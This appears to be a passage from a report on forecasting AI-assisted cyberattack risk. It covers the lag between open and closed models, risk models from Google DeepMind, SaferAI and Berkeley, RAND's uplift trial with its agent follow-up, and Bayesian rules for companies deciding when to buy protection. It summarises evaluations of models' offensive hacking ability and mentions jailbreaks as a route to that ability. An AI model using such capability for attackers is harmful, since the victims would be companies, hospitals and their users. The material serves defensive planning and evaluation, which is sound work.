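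The calculation assumes a constant lag, but the lag has shortened. AISI measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the midpoint has since fallen from 8 months to 5.5. If it fell by the same amount again, to 3 months, an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would be due in early December 2026. The lag could also lengthen after a sudden advance. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which prompted the warnings.

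The lag may also depend on developers' methods. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, meaning that it trained its own model on the output of Anthropic's. If distillation explains some of the progress of open models, restricting access to a closed model should slow its imitators, and open models would take longer to match Mythos Preview than to match models sold to the public.

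Test scores can make the gap between open and closed models look narrower than it is. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model AISI tested, did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time, so by that measure V4-Pro trailed by more than seven months. In the United States, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind Claude Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had built and kept out of training data, although the two were close on hacking tasks. Recall of older tests may explain part of that difference. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap mostly to reliability. Kimi K3 has solved tasks in a benchmark of long attacks on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025, but the best closed models are much better at continuing an attack after setbacks.

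Lower reliability matters less when an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that completes an attack in one of ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones, has a 52% chance of at least one success in seven independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁷). Attempts are also cheap. AISI put a full cyber range run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Failed attempts may alert a company that monitors its network, but an attacker with a thousand targets can move on to the next. Harm could therefore begin before an open model matches the closed one it trails.

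Large models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal values that make up a model, and few criminals own hardware that can hold it. They could rent the hardware or wait for a smaller model, so the hardware requirement probably delays less organised groups more than states.

Attackers can also get the ability through jailbreaks, stolen models and systems that states build. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra exists by the end of February 2027, and an independent 20% chance that a particular hostile group has obtained similar ability by another route. The chance that the group has it by then is 60% (1 − 0.5 × 0.8). A company that expects attention from well-funded groups should plan for less time than the open-weight lag implies, while one that mainly fears opportunistic criminals can rely more on the dates in the table.

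## Combining early and late measures

The planning dates for 2027 come from a single measure, the lag between open and closed models. Several research groups have instead tried to combine laboratory tests with records of real attacks. Three of their proposals are detailed enough to follow step by step, and each relies at some point on experts' guesses.

### Google's basket of attacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) bases its choice of tests on what attackers do. The Google DeepMind team analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Mandiant's accounts of real breaches, and picked seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through zero-days. They compare this set to the basket of goods that statisticians price to measure inflation. If AI makes these attacks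 cheaper, criminals may launch more of them.

The researchers then divided attacks into seven phases and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost. The largest bottleneck was weaponization, which means building the malware or exploit.

| Phase | Average share of an attack's cost | Fall in total cost if AI halved this phase |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 18.0% |
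| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 9.6% |
| Final goal, such as stealing data | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Delivery to the target | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Remote control of the victim's machines | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Installation | 3.2% | 1.6% |

The team then chose 50 unpublished hacking puzzles from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) to cover the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, solved 11 of them. It solved 40% of the tasks that involved hiding from defenders but only 6% of those that involved exploiting a flaw.

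The scores are long out of date, but they illustrate what the cost shares add. Hiding matters mostly during installation and remote control, which together account for less than 10% of an attack's cost, so a model that made both phases free would barely lower the total. But hiding can matter more than these shares suggest, because an intruder who fails to hide may lose everything already spent.

The source of the cost shares is the weakest part of this method. Ten security experts at Google estimated how many days and how much money a colleague of average skill would need, without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the 2020 SolarWinds spying campaign. The researchers valued a year of the colleague's work at $500,000. Six of the attacks had only one original estimate, although a second expert commented on each. SolarWinds alone raised the average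 cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

A criminal gang may also spend its time and money very differently from a Google employee. A gang that buys ready-made malware spends little on weaponization, so AI that writes malware would save it less than the table implies. Converting a 40% success rate into days of work saved requires another judgement, because the puzzle results show only whether the AI succeeded.

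### From test scores to yearly damage

A December 2025 study from the research organisation SaferAI continues the chain as far as money. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated the expected yearly damage from nine kinds of attack as

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The study first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using threat reports and past cases. Experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Each expert gave a range as well as a best guess. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew random values from these ranges many times to produce a spread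 of possible totals.

When an estimate multiplies several factors, small errors in each can produce a large error in the total. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $10 million. If AI raises all four factors by 30%, the damage rises to $28.6 million (1.3⁴ = 2.86). If it raises each by only 10%, the damage is $14.6 million. Assuming 30% when the true rise is 10% would therefore nearly double the estimate.

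According to the model, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs, and reduced it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and spying by the most capable states.

Those two reductions are doubtful because of how the researchers got the numbers. They approached 43 human experts, and the nine who accepted covered one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts, and one human checked the answers. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers an average even if the typical case stays the same. If an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $20 million one time in ten, the average is $2.9 million, but an estimator who ignores the rare case puts it at $1 million.

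In the one scenario where both groups gave estimates, the human experts predicted increases in total damage that could be over ten times as large as those the simulated experts predicted. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities of success but disagreed on quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also had lapses. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

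Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of the four factors, which is the model's weakest point. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond. The researchers suggest adding a fifth factor for access, which would let the model account for safeguards and the open-weight lag.

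Benchmarks also become less informative as they saturate. The highest setting in the model describes AI that solves the hardest tasks chosen from both benchmarks. Mythos Preview has nearly saturated Cybench, so any factor that depends on Cybench can hardly reflect later progress.

### Phishing in separate variables

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, begins by criticising many existing company thresholds for relying only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. Google, Amazon and Microsoft define their cyber thresholds in terms of uplift, so a test of a model working alone cannot show whether the model has crossed them. Meta's threshold instead describes outcomes, such as large-scale fraud.

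The Berkeley researchers propose combining benchmarks, red-team tests and other evidence in a Bayesian network. For phishing, they separate several effects of AI: more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure, greater volume and better countermeasures.

A simplified calculation with mostly invented figures shows why it matters to measure filtering and clicking separately. Suppose criminals send 10,000 emails, 20% get past the filters and 5% of the recipients click, which makes 100 clicks. If AI-written emails are 4.5 times as likely to get a click, the figure Microsoft reported, the criminals would get 450 clicks. But if AI also improves the filters, so that only 5% of emails get through, they would get about 113. Someone who counted only clicks would see a small increase and miss the large changes in both rates.

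The network can also be used to reason backwards from evidence to causes, so early and late measures can together support a conclusion that neither supports alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI has made emails more persuasive and an independent 50% chance that filters have improved enough to cancel the effect. The number of successful attacks stays flat if both have happened or neither has, so a flat count alone leaves the chance of more persuasive emails at 50%. If a filter company then shows that its filters improved that much, the chance rises to 100%, because the count would have fallen if the emails had not also become more persuasive.

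The phishing study produces a set of variables to monitor, and the researchers deliberately propose no single threshold. The links between the variables are the weakest part. A laboratory can measure how often volunteers click on an email, but someone still has to estimate how many more emails criminals will send once writing them costs almost nothing. That estimate relies on expert guesswork, as the other two proposals do.

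### Attacking with and without AI

A controlled trial can replace some of these guesses by giving AI to one group of people and not to another. AISI commissioned RAND to run one, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

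AI made little measurable difference to whether participants completed a whole attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant.

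The trial was too small to detect moderate effects. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not. With completion rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points, which is larger than the 18-point gain. The trial would have needed about 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

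Even an exact gain in percentage points cannot be entered directly into a risk model that multiplies its inputs, because the gain's relative effect depends on the starting rate. An 18-point gain nearly doubles a success rate of 20% but raises a rate of 60% by less than a third.

Two other findings are useful for modelling. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helps people get started more than it helps them finish. That would affect the number of attackers more than their success rate. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to ask again three or more times, so refusals substantially slowed about one AI user in five.

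Results from a hacking contest suggested the opposite about skill. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day event with 36 challenges run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. It compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams were not assigned at random, so those with agents may have differed in other ways, which makes the contest weaker evidence about cause than RAND's trial. But the AI tools in the contest were agents, which act on their own and are closer to what attackers now use than the chatbots in RAND's trial.

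The trial's results were out of date within four weeks of RAND publishing them. On 25 June, RAND reported that it had given the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These included the harder challenges, which participants with eight hours and a chatbot had failed to solve. The agent's instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process froze.

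RAND's follow-up had no human comparison group, so it tested capability and did not directly measure uplift. But a novice who could install the agent would gain far more than 18 points on challenges that almost no novice could finish.

The models improved faster than the trial could be run and published. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, task length would have roughly doubled in the nearly nine months between the trial's start and its publication. At AISI's revised doubling time of 4.7 months, it would have grown about 3.7-fold. Uplift trials are the best evidence for the link these models most need, but a trial run only once may cover tools that attackers have already replaced. A standing group of volunteers who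 repeated a short trial with each new model would give more current figures.

### Two signals and a decision

A company can combine signals without modelling the whole chain. It needs a starting probability, or prior, and a likelihood ratio for each signal. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears among companies that will suffer an attack, divided by how often it appears among companies that will not.

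Suppose that 200 of 10,000 companies (2%) will suffer a serious AI-assisted attack this year. A laboratory test shows that models can take over a certain kind of network, which 80% of the future victims and 20% of the other companies have. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4. The test result applies to 160 future victims and 1,960 other companies, so a company with such a network has a 7.5% chance of an attack (160 / 2,120).

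Now suppose that AI agents are found probing the systems of half of the future victims among these companies and a tenth of the others, a ratio of 5. Then 80 future victims and 196 other companies have both signals. The probability that a company with both signals is a future victim is 29% (80 / 276).

The earlier cost-loss example set thresholds of 5% for the £50,000 protection and 20% for the £200,000 one. Suppose the first secures the office network and the second secures the factory, with £1 million at stake in each. The laboratory result alone justifies protecting the office, but the company also needs evidence from the probes before it should protect the factory.

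Not seeing a signal is also evidence. If the company watches for agents and sees none, its probability estimate falls from 7.5% to 4.3%, just below the threshold for the cheaper protection. The company should then cancel that protection if it can get most of its money back.

These results depend on ratios that nobody has measured. If both signals had a ratio of 3, the final probability would be 16%, and the factory would stay unprotected.

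### Signals that overlap

The jump to 29% assumes that the two signals are independent once one knows whether an attack is coming, so that companies with the vulnerable kind of network are probed no more often than others. That is unlikely, because weakly defended networks attract more probing in general, including from attackers who give up.

Suppose that, among companies with that kind of network, agents probe a quarter of those that will escape harm instead of a tenth. Both signals then apply to 80 future victims and 490 other companies, so the probability of harm is 14%. The probes still add information, but their ratio is 2 instead of 5. A company that multiplied the original ratios would spend £200,000 even though its 14% risk is below its 20% threshold.

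The error from treating related signals as independent grows with the number of signals. If a company read five independent reports, each of which doubled the odds of an attack, its estimate of the chance of an attack would rise from 2% to 39%. If all five reports repeated a single test result, the odds should double only once, and the correct estimate would be about 4%.

Several signals from 2026 overlapped in this way. Anthropic's study of banned accounts and Verizon's analysis of misuse used nearly the same records. The NCSC's December warning relied on AISI's Zero Energy result, so a company that had already acted on that result should not count the warning as separate evidence of what models can do. The warning did add the NCSC's judgement about which British networks were weak.

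Tests can also share a flaw without sharing data. If live security teams stop most AI intruders, every cyber range without defenders will overstate the danger, so agreement among those ranges does not show that they are accurate. Combining measures from different stages is usually more informative, because a range result and a rise in attempted attacks are less likely to be wrong for the same reason than two range results.

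### Acting in stages

Since signals arrive over time, a company can spread its response over time as well.

| Measure | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Cyber ranges; tests on real software | Cheap steps that are easy to reverse: list the systems exposed to the internet, rehearse recovery, rent extra monitoring |
| Middle | Uplift trials; misuse logs; agents probing real networks | Costly steps: replace old systems, hire a round-the-clock security team |
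| Late | Breach counts; dwell time; insurance claims | Correct the prior and the ratios; stop paying for steps that did not help |

The company should write down the triggers in advance, because a board that has already agreed what a failed or successful test means will find it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, similarly urged governments to establish a framework for decisions even though nobody knew exactly what AI attackers would be able to do, or when.

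Late measures matter because a small error in the prior can change later decisions. If breach data showed that 1% of companies suffered such attacks rather than 2%, the laboratory result would raise the chance to only 3.9%, and both signals together would raise it to 17%, so neither purchase would be worthwhile. With a prior of 3%, the figures would be 11% and 38%, and both purchases would still make sense.

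Current breach reports don't have the data for that correction. Verizon counts breaches, but the rule needs the share of companies that suffered one. Insurers know how many companies they cover, so they could calculate a rate. Correcting the ratios is harder, because it requires records of which warning signs each victim had seen before the attack. Aguirre and colleagues recommended a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious activity. In *AI Security Priorities*, industry and government experts ranked sharing incident reports and threat intelligence as their second most important priority.

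### When harm outruns the middle signal

The staged design fails if the attack comes after the middle signal but before the costly protection is ready. In the example with independent signals, 276 companies see both signals and spend £200,000 each, or £55.2 million in total. Of these, 80 would lose £1 million each without the protection. If it is ready in time for all 80, it prevents £80 million in losses, leaving the group £24.8 million better off.

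If the protection takes 60 days to install and half of the 80 attacks come sooner, the group still spends £55.2 million but prevents only £40 million of losses. It would have done better to leave the factories unprotected. The scheme breaks even when about 25 of the 80 attacks (31%) arrive too early.

This could have happened in 2026. AISI's April result would have triggered the cheap steps. The next obvious measure was RAND's uplift trial, a sound study whose reassuring result applied to older tools. A company that read it on 28 May would have found little reason to spend more. But on 25 June, RAND reported that agents had solved every challenge. If the company had then started work that took 60 days, it would have finished on 24 August, four weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. If it had started on 28 May, it would have finished on the day of the release.

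That delay probably did most companies little harm, since no matching surge in attacks has appeared. The next delay could do more. GPT-5.6 Sol went from a published fix to a working exploit in five hours, which left no time for any measure in between, and agents probing a network may break into it the same day.

A company can shorten the dangerous gap by preparing for the costly step early, for example by choosing a supplier and agreeing a contract without yet paying for the work. Suppose preparation cut the share of attacks that arrive too soon from half to a tenth. The protection would then prevent £72 million of losses for £55.2 million. But all 2,120 companies with the vulnerable kind of network would have to prepare, because they wouldn't know in advance which of them would be probed. The arrangement pays only if preparation costs less than about £7,900 per company.

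Organisations with more to lose should not wait for the middle signal. A hospital that could lose £5 million would be right to buy the £200,000 protection at any probability above 4%, so the 7.5% probability from the laboratory result alone would be enough.
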